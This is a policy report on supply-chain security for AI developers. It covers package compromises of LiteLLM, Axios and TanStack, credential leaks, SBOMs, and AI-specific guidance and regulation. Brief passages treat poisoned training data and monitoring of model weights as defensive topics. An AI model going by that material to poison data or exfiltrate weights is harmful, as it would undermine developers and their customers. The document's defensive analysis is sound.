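A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. It is most useful after an attack, when a company needs to know whether it uses the affected component. After researchers disclosed a serious flaw in the logging library Log4j in December 2021, one US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Responding was difficult partly because Log4j was built into other companies' products, and many customers didn't know it was there. With accurate SBOMs, they could have searched for it in minutes.

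LiteLLM has the same problem, since many people install it only because another tool depends on it. But a bill of materials can't prevent an attack like the one in March, because it would have listed version 1.82.8 as an ordinary component until somebody discovered it was malicious.

A list of a product's components can also leave out the programs used to build it. Trivy ran in LiteLLM's pipeline but was not part of LiteLLM, so an accurate list of LiteLLM's components would not have included it. To find such exposure, a company also needs an inventory of its build tools and a record of which versions ran on which day.

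Software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a piece of software, are often inaccurate. In 2024, researchers including Sheng Yu and Heng Yin ran four popular SBOM generators, including Trivy, on 7,876 open-source projects and found large differences between their results. The tools interpreted the same dependency files differently, and some missed indirect dependencies. The researchers also showed that an attacker could write a dependency file that hid a component from a generator.

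An AI software bill of materials (SBOM) lists models and datasets as well as software components. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for them. If developers had filled in such fields, investigators could have quickly identified the models trained on LAION-5B after the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse images in it. But unlike a program's dependencies, which software can read from the program's files, a model's training data can't be fully recovered from its weights, so an AI SBOM is only as reliable as the developer's records and honesty.

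### Limiting the damage

The damage from malicious code depends on what it can reach. OpenAI's signing workflow, for example, ran Axios in the same job that received the signing certificate. A safer design uses one job to download the dependencies and build the program, and a second to sign it without running any outside code. Better still, a separate device can hold the signing key and return signatures without revealing it. An intruder might still get the device to sign something, but couldn't steal the key.

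Employees' computers need similar limits, as OpenAI found in the TanStack attack. Programmers' computers run a lot of new outside code, so an AI developer should assume that some will be infected and keep weights on systems that these computers can't read from directly. The SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data would add protection. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice. No public case report shows how well such separation works at a leading AI developer.

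When credentials leak, it matters whether a company cancels the old ones before issuing new ones. Aqua Security replaced Trivy's credentials after the February theft, but took several days and didn't cancel all the old ones at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials as they were issued. Cancelling every old credential first avoids this, but may stop the company's own systems until the new credentials are in place.

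The October attack on LiteLLM began with a leaked key that the team had not cancelled. On 27 May, someone on the team put a file containing the master key to an experimental service in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but missed the master key. On 10 October, The Vanguard USA reports, the attacker used it to enter the service and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the whole organisation. The attacker used this token to run workflows that stole two engineers' tokens, which led to the malicious release.

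The service needed a token only to propose code changes. If LiteLLM had given it a token with just that permission, the leaked master key would have been much less useful. Cancelling the key any time in the four and a half months before 10 October would have closed this route altogether.

Customers had much less time, because about four and a half hours after the malicious release appeared, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A company that replaced its credentials the next morning would have been too late. Credentials that expire within an hour would have protected it without any action by staff.

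### Money and staff for open-source projects

Many of these defences require work from maintainers who have little time. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 60% of respondents said they were unpaid. A volunteer can switch on trusted publishing in an afternoon, but reviewing every workflow and watching for unexpected releases takes ongoing work.

Some of the money for this work now comes from companies that rely on the software. Alpha-Omega, an open-source security fund backed by large technology companies, supports two security posts at the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. The people in those posts worked with LiteLLM's maintainers after the March attack and helped them adopt trusted publishing. In January 2026 Anthropic promised the foundation $1.5 million over two years.

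PyPI has also tried to remove packages faster by giving more weight to reports from trusted researchers. It can automatically block a package that receives enough of these reports, as it did with Telnyx in March. That block came nearly two hours after the first report, compared with 72 minutes in the LiteLLM case. Two incidents are too few to judge the system, but they suggest that automation helps only once enough trusted people have reported a package.

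There is little evidence of how many attacks such funding prevents, because prevented attacks are harder to count than salaries and security reviews.

### AI models that look for flaws

AI companies have begun giving suppliers access to strong models to help them find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The project's partners include Nvidia, Broadcom, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so it covers several of AI developers' main suppliers. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI also supports defenders with its models through its Daybreak programme.

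In early results, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mozilla said version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found with the model. There is also evidence from outside the AI companies. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

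Finding flaws has moved faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic's model had found. This was partly because the discoveries were recent, but someone also has to confirm each report, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else.

Poor reports take up time too. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports had described a real vulnerability. His team ended its cash rewards for reports in January 2026. Stenberg later said the reports had become much better, but there were now far more of them. Good reports are more useful than invented ones, but they also create more work.

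In late 2025, volunteers who work on the video tool FFmpeg complained that Google's AI system was reporting flaws in obscure parts of their code without supplying fixes. Google and others have since put more emphasis on sending a fix with the report. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in funding from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies, partly to help maintainers deal with the growing number of AI-generated reports.

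More fixes also mean more updates, which makes delaying them riskier. If researchers find ten times as many flaws, a customer that delays every release by a week will run software with more publicly known flaws. It will have to rely more on the exception for security updates, and therefore on the people who decide which updates qualify.

Finding flaws in code would have done little against the three package attacks in the table below, because none of them exploited a mistake in the code that LiteLLM, Axios or TanStack gave their users. A model could also review workflows, but free tools such as zizmor already check for the setting that exposed TanStack.

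### Which defences would have stopped the three attacks

Defences marked "customer" protect only the organisations that use them. The other defences would have blocked the attack at the project itself, at least by the route the attackers took.

| Defence | LiteLLM, 24 March | Axios, 31 March | TanStack, 11 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pins dependencies to hashes | Yes, unless it updated the pin during the attack | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception |
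| Customer waits one day | Yes | Yes | Probably, but npm's final removal time is not public |
| Customer requires an attestation from the usual pipeline | No, LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing | Yes | No, the attestations were valid |
| Project pins its build tools to hashes | Yes, the malicious Trivy would not have run | No | No |
| Project allows only short-lived publishing credentials | Yes, there would have been no permanent token to steal | Yes, though the attackers still controlled the maintainer's computer | No, TanStack already did this |
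| Project keeps publishing credentials away from other build steps | Yes | No, the token came from the maintainer's computer | No, the malware ran in the release job itself |
| Project builds at SLSA Level 3 | No, the attackers bypassed the pipeline | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Customer keeps a bill of materials | No, but it could find affected systems faster | No, but the same benefit | No, but the same benefit |
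| AI search for flaws in the library's code | No | No | No, unless it also covered the build workflow |

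## Laws, standards and purchasing rules

A company can adopt most software defences on its own, but governments and large customers can also require them. As of December 2026, few binding rules apply to the suppliers of AI developers, and most of those cover companies that sell to a government or sell products in the European Union. The documents written specifically about AI supply chains are voluntary.

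| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Allied agencies' guidance on AI supply chains | Nobody | Revised in March 2026 |
| G7 guidance on AI bills of materials | Nobody | Published in May 2026 |
| Section 1513 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 | The Defense Department, and its AI contractors once it changes its purchasing rules | Law since December 2025, with no deadline for the security framework |
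| US federal software attestations | Software suppliers, if an agency asks for one | Optional for agencies since January 2026 |
| US bans on certain foreign equipment | Government buyers and their contractors | In force, with a proposal to reorganise them |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Reporting duties since September 2026, most others from December 2027 |
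| EU AI Act, security duty | Developers of the most capable models | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data centres, IT service companies and designated suppliers | Introduced in November 2025 |
| SEMI E187 | Makers of chip-factory machines, if a customer requires it | In use since 2022 |

### Guidance from eight security agencies

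In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on supply-chain risks for organisations that build or use AI. Seven foreign agencies, including the US National Security Agency, helped revise it and co-signed a new edition in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes, including new advice on quarantining outside data and testing how models perform.

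The agencies divide the AI supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the copy published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, contains the full text. Its main recommendations are:

- **Data:** Keep outside data on isolated machines until automated tests have checked it for malicious content.
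- **Models:** Use file formats that can't run code, and keep a register of the model versions that staff have tested and approved.
- **Software:** Check signatures, scan for malware and give each program only the permissions it needs.
- **Infrastructure and hardware:** Accept only signed drivers and firmware, and manage servers over a separate network with its own login.
- **Third-party services:** Put security duties in the contract, such as a right to audit the supplier and limits on training models with the customer's data.

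The agencies also want customers to ask for bills of materials and to make sure that suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them. Prompt reporting may not be enough, so contracts also need a deadline for supplying the details of a breach. Mixpanel told OpenAI about its breach quickly but took more than two weeks to hand over the affected data.

Some of the advice is hard to apply to a large model. The agencies recommend reproducible builds, in which the customer assembles a model from its components and checks the result against a published fingerprint. This can work for the software around a model, but usually not for the weights. They also suggest training several models on different data and comparing their answers, which could expose a poisoned dataset. They acknowledge that this takes extra resources and may not be practical for lower-risk systems. For a leading model, it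 could multiply the developer's largest cost.

The agencies give little advice on AI hardware. They write that most of its risks resemble those of conventional equipment, and that customers should follow existing processes to keep it free of malicious content, but no existing process can do this for a chip with billions of transistors.

Each organisation decides for itself which measures to adopt, and nobody checks. There seems to be no public count of how many have followed the guidance.

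### The G7's ingredient list for AI

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on AI software bills of materials (AI SBOMs), which recommends recording 50 pieces of information in seven groups. Thirteen describe each model, including its maker, its fingerprint and any earlier model it came from. Ten describe each dataset, including its source and how it was collected and labelled.

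Only two of the 50 items concern infrastructure: a list of the software needed to run the system, including firmware, and a link to a hardware bill of materials, if one exists. A developer could therefore complete all 50 items without naming any chipmaker.

A dataset's fingerprint is also less useful when the dataset is a list of web addresses, because the fingerprint stays the same if someone replaces the images at those addresses. To detect a replacement, the developer would need a fingerprint of each image it downloaded.

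The working group considered adding an item on how much an AI system can do without human approval, which would help a customer judge the damage a compromised system could cause. It decided against a separate item, noting that countries may deal with this in other ways, including safety rules. It also warns that a bill of materials can't protect a supply chain unless companies connect it to tools that search for known vulnerabilities.

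The G7 guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies updated the equivalent list for ordinary software, which also creates no new duties. The updated list, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), adds each component's fingerprint, which would help a company check whether its copy of a release is genuine or altered.

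### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's suppliers

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department buys. The framework has to cover supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data, as well as theft, tampering and dishonest staff. Its strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

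The department must then change its purchasing rules to require contractors to follow the framework. The requirement covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department, so it could bind a cloud operator as well as an AI developer. A data contractor that works only for the developer has no such agreement, so the rules would cover it only if they made the developer pass its duties on to the contractor.

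Section 1513 also requires the department to weigh the benefits of each security requirement against any resulting slowdown in AI development. It sets no deadline for the framework, but the department had to send Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *CMMC For AI?* (2026). Section 1512 called for a review of how the department secures its AI, with findings due on 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026). Neither the framework nor either report appears to be public.

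Congress wanted the department to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. But on 13 July the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to begin in November. It also began reviewing the whole scheme to reduce bureaucracy and help small companies win contracts. Contractors still have to assess themselves under the first phase. Congress first provided for CMMC in the defence act for fiscal 2020, so even a rule with a clear legal basis can take more than six years to come fully into effect.

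Two senators have proposed more specific duties. Their bill, S. 5601, would cover companies whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million, if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. These contractors would have to describe their supply-chain security when they bid, confirm the information every 90 days, and report within 72 hours anything that posed an acute risk to national security. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the senators introduced the bill on 29 September and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

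Purchasing rules leave a gap because they don't bind a developer that has no contract. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies but left out Anthropic, while the two were in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models.

### Federal software attestations become optional

From 2022, US policy required federal agencies to obtain an attestation from the companies whose software they used, which was a declaration that the company followed certain secure practices when it wrote the software. The White House budget office withdrew the policy on 23 January 2026. The office's director, Vought (2026), wrote in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* that the policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected insecure hardware.

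Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). They may keep using the old attestation form and may write contracts that entitle them to a bill of materials. A supplier could therefore face different demands from each agency. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this will increase uncertainty for companies that sell software to the government.

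Vought had a point about paperwork, because a supplier could sign the form honestly and still have a build pipeline as exposed as TanStack's. The policy also didn't require attestations for open-source software that agencies downloaded for free, so it would not have applied directly to most of the packages attacked in 2026. But a signed declaration gave the government a way to act against a supplier that lied. The policy had been in full operation for less than two years when it ended, and neither side seems to have published evidence on whether suppliers that signed had fewer breaches.

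### Restrictions on foreign equipment

American rules are stricter about where certain equipment comes from. Since 2020, a law called section 889 has barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that rely on telecommunications or video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese manufacturers. The ban applies even if the company doesn't use the equipment for its government work, so an AI developer that sells to the government can't build its network around Huawei equipment.

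In June 2026 the government proposed gathering this and similar bans into one part of its purchasing rules (Mondaq, *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework*, 2026). Contractors would apply the same standard of reasonable inquiry to all the bans and have 72 hours to report a problem. Agencies would have to share information about substantial supply-chain risks with a central council.

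A further ban takes effect in December 2027, when agencies must stop buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. CXMT and YMTC make memory, which every server needs. The ban will not stop a private developer from using servers with these chips for its own work.

In May the Pentagon also proposed a rule that would require contractors, and subcontractors at any level, to disclose foreign ownership or influence if their contract exceeded $5 million. The rule would generally exempt commercial products and services, according to the National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026), so it might not cover ordinary chips and servers. More restrictions may follow, because the proposals for the next defence act include new limits on sourcing (Field, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

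No general rule bars American companies from installing Chinese equipment in their data centres. In February 2026 Reuters reported that, ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US administration had shelved a plan to restrict sales of such equipment.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to suppliers regardless of who their customers are. It covers almost any hardware or software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including servers, network cards and paid programs. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to design these products securely, fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period and keep a bill of materials. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

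The reporting duties came first, on 11 September 2026. They apply when a manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security:

1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification with any measures that users can take.
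3. It sends a final report within 14 days of having a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the notification for an incident.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties cover products sold before the law took effect, so a server maker would have to report that attackers had exploited a flaw in the management controller of a machine it sold in 2023. A software release that spreads malicious code can also count as a severe incident.

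The required bill of materials has to list only a product's direct dependencies, but a malicious component is often an indirect dependency, as it was in the Axios attack. The manufacturer also doesn't have to give the list to its customers.

Online services that are not part of a product fall mostly under the EU's NIS2 directive. It requires cloud companies and data-centre operators to manage the risks from their suppliers and to report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours.

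The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties had applied for less than three months at the start of December, and there seem to be no published figures on reports received or attacks stopped early. Threat models lack a count of incidents that doesn't depend on suppliers' willingness to go public. The reports could eventually provide one, but outsiders would benefit only if the authorities published totals.

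### The AI Act's security duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk to adequately protect those models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that leading models exceed.

The details are in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to the company.

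By signing, developers promise to track every copy of their unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and use confidential computing where appropriate. They also promise to check training data for signs of tampering and to report a serious breach involving a model within five days of learning about it.

Under the code, each developer names the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include outsiders who don't work for a state, dishonest insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The code doesn't specifically require protection against foreign intelligence services, so it is far less demanding than the SL5 draft.

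The code also puts no duty on the developer's suppliers. If a cloud operator or testing company causes a breach, the developer is responsible, which gives developers a reason to put security terms in their contracts. A supplier is more likely to accept those terms if it needs the developer's business.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent AI developers requests about their security that month. Such requests can reveal a developer's plans and records, but they are an early step and don't show that security has improved.

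### Britain's bill

The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to extend rules that already cover services such as energy and water. As introduced, it would regulate data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Large AI data centres use far more than ten megawatts. The bill would also cover medium and large companies that manage other organisations' IT systems.

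Regulators could designate a regulated organisation's supplier as a "critical supplier" if its failure could disrupt an essential service badly enough to significantly affect the economy or daily life. A firm that maintains the control software of many data centres might qualify, but a volunteer-run software library probably wouldn't, since the test concerns businesses that supply a regulated organisation directly.

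Regulated companies would have to give first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. Data centres and IT service companies would also have to tell customers likely to suffer harm. The most serious failures could bring a fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

AI developers would not come under the bill just because they train models. A British developer would benefit as a customer, but the bill would not require it to protect its model weights. Many details depend on later regulations, so companies would not have to comply with everything as soon as the bill became law.

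### A standard for factory machines

Industry has sometimes moved faster than governments. In January 2022, SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, published the E187 standard, which a group in Taiwan that included TSMC had drafted. TSMC had a strong reason to take part because a computer virus had stopped its factories in 2018.

E187 covers new factory machines that run Windows or Linux. The maker has to supply an operating system that still receives security updates, secure the machine's network connections, protect it against malware and make it keep security logs. A companion standard, E188, covers scanning a machine for malware before delivery and installation, the check that failed in 2018.

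E187 has no legal force of its own, but TSMC has written it into its purchasing requirements. Machine makers have a strong reason to comply because TSMC is the largest foundry. Other factories buy the same models, so they may get more secure machines without negotiating for them.

E187 does little for machines already running when it was introduced, which can stay in use for decades. It also wouldn't have stopped Chen Li-ming from photographing TSMC's files. No published study seems to compare infections at factories before and after the standard.

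AI developers have less power over their main hardware suppliers than TSMC has over its own. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to someone else. Developers have more power over data contractors and testing companies, which may get much of their income from one large customer.

### What developers ask of their suppliers

AI developers publish their own safety frameworks, which describe how they will protect more dangerous models. The frameworks mostly set goals for the developer and contain few specific requirements for suppliers.

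In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, Anthropic promised to secure the chain of systems and software used to build its models, with measures such as a software inventory and careful hardware purchasing. The policy also required Anthropic to document how models would stay protected on a partner's machines. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covered secure development and the supply chain in its security controls for highly capable models. Google DeepMind's framework recommended levels of protection based on RAND's scale, so it indirectly included RAND's expectations of suppliers.

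Outsiders can't tell from these documents what contracts with cloud operators or data contractors contain. OpenAI did not publish the stricter vendor requirements it announced after the Mixpanel breach. A supplier that works for three developers may have to meet three unpublished sets of requirements, and outsiders can't check whether they cover the same weaknesses.

Developers can normally rewrite their own frameworks, but California's SB 53 gives those frameworks some legal force. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a framework that explains how they secure unreleased model weights. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law lets each developer decide how strong its protection should be, so a company that promises less can comply more easily.

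### Binding duties or voluntary guidance

The main argument for binding rules is that a supplier doesn't pay for most of the harm its breach causes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a data contractor can cut its yearly risk of a breach from 2% to 1% by spending $1 million a year. A breach would cost the contractor $20 million and its customers $500 million. The contractor would save an average of only $200,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend the $1 million. But its customers would save an average of $5 million a year, five times what the contractor would spend.

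The customers could solve this by paying the contractor more for better security. That is harder when they are competitors, because each would prefer the others to pay and none can easily check the security it has bought. The American think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that private companies probably underinvest in security for this reason. The paper draws on input from 21 experts and proposes a security standard for AI data centres that governments could use in purchasing and export decisions. NIST's draft and the SL5 draft are later steps towards such a standard, but neither is binding.

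Opponents of binding rules reply that officials tend to measure what is easy to document, and that detailed rules go out of date quickly. A regulation written in 2024 might have required scanning software for known flaws, and the scanner exposed LiteLLM to attack. IAPS itself notes that foreign attackers often breach high-security government systems, which have had to follow strict rules for years.

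These objections are weaker against a duty to report incidents, which doesn't specify how a company must build anything. Reporting also addresses a recurring problem in the case reports, where customers learn of a breach late or only when the supplier chooses. IAPS recommends that AI companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses. Records of near misses would help analysts estimate how often a breach at a supplier reaches a developer.

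Reporting also has drawbacks. A company under attack has to use staff time to fill in forms, and a European cloud operator with British and American customers could face several regimes with different definitions. A central collection of unfixed vulnerabilities would attract spies. The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities delay passing on a report for good security reasons, but spies could still steal it from the office that first receives it.

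### Who should pay for open-source security

Early drafts of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act alarmed open-source developers. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that it could become liable for any product containing its code, even if it earned nothing from the sale. Such liability might have led volunteers to stop publishing code or to exclude European users.

The final law puts most of the responsibility on companies that sell products. A volunteer who publishes a library without making a business of it has no duties. A company that builds the library into a product must check it with due care, report any vulnerability it finds to the maintainer, and share any fix it has written. Foundations and other organisations that support commercially used projects over the long term, called "stewards", must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but can't be fined.

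This arrangement places the duty on those who earn money from the software and can afford to check it. It doesn't pay maintainers, though, and could add to the reports that unpaid maintainers already struggle to handle.

Product liability will put further pressure on sellers. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt new rules that count software as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm caused by defects, including some security failures. The rules exempt free software supplied outside a business, but a manufacturer that includes it in a product is liable for the whole product. Only individuals can claim, so an AI developer whose weights were stolen through a faulty library would have to rely on its contracts.

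Subsidies directly address maintainers' lack of time. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for instance, uses public money to pay for maintenance of widely used open-source software. But somebody has to choose which projects to fund, and XZ Utils looked unimportant until 2024. Subsidies also give the companies that use a library no reason to pin its version or limit what it can access.

Liability works best on profitable companies, which can afford to separate their signing keys from outside code without public money. Subsidies work better for volunteers, because the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give them the time they need to review a build workflow.

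### Replacing Chinese components

IAPS also wants governments to list the data-centre components that now come from China and to move production of the important ones elsewhere. It warns that someone could tamper with equipment such as cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and that China could cut off supplies during a conflict. It suggests that the US Commerce Department discourage purchases of Chinese components through technology-import rules and the conditions it attaches to exports of AI chips.

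There is stronger evidence for the danger of depending on Chinese supplies than for the danger of tampering. China has already restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in electronics, during disputes over chips. On tampering, Reuters reported in 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries, but its sources were anonymous and nobody published a technical analysis.

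Moving production doesn't remove the risk of tampering. IAPS accepts that equipment made elsewhere may also be vulnerable, and the best-documented case of equipment being altered in transit involved the US National Security Agency. A factory in a friendly country may buy its circuit boards or firmware from China, so buyers can learn little from a country-of-assembly label about who had access to the parts.

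Replacement also takes time. An entire data centre could stand idle if a developer had to wait six months for one transformer from another country. A ban that took effect before other factories had expanded would mostly raise prices, and might push developers to build in countries with looser rules and weaker protection.

The cost is easier to justify for some parts than for others. A management controller or network card runs firmware and handles data, so a hidden change could give an attacker access to the servers. A cooling controller on the same network could also give an attacker a way in or a means of stopping the machines, but separating it from the servers costs a developer much less than replacing it. A steel rack has no electronics to hack. For a large transformer without remote controls, the main worry is getting a replacement, and a spare in storage may solve that sooner than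 a new factory would.
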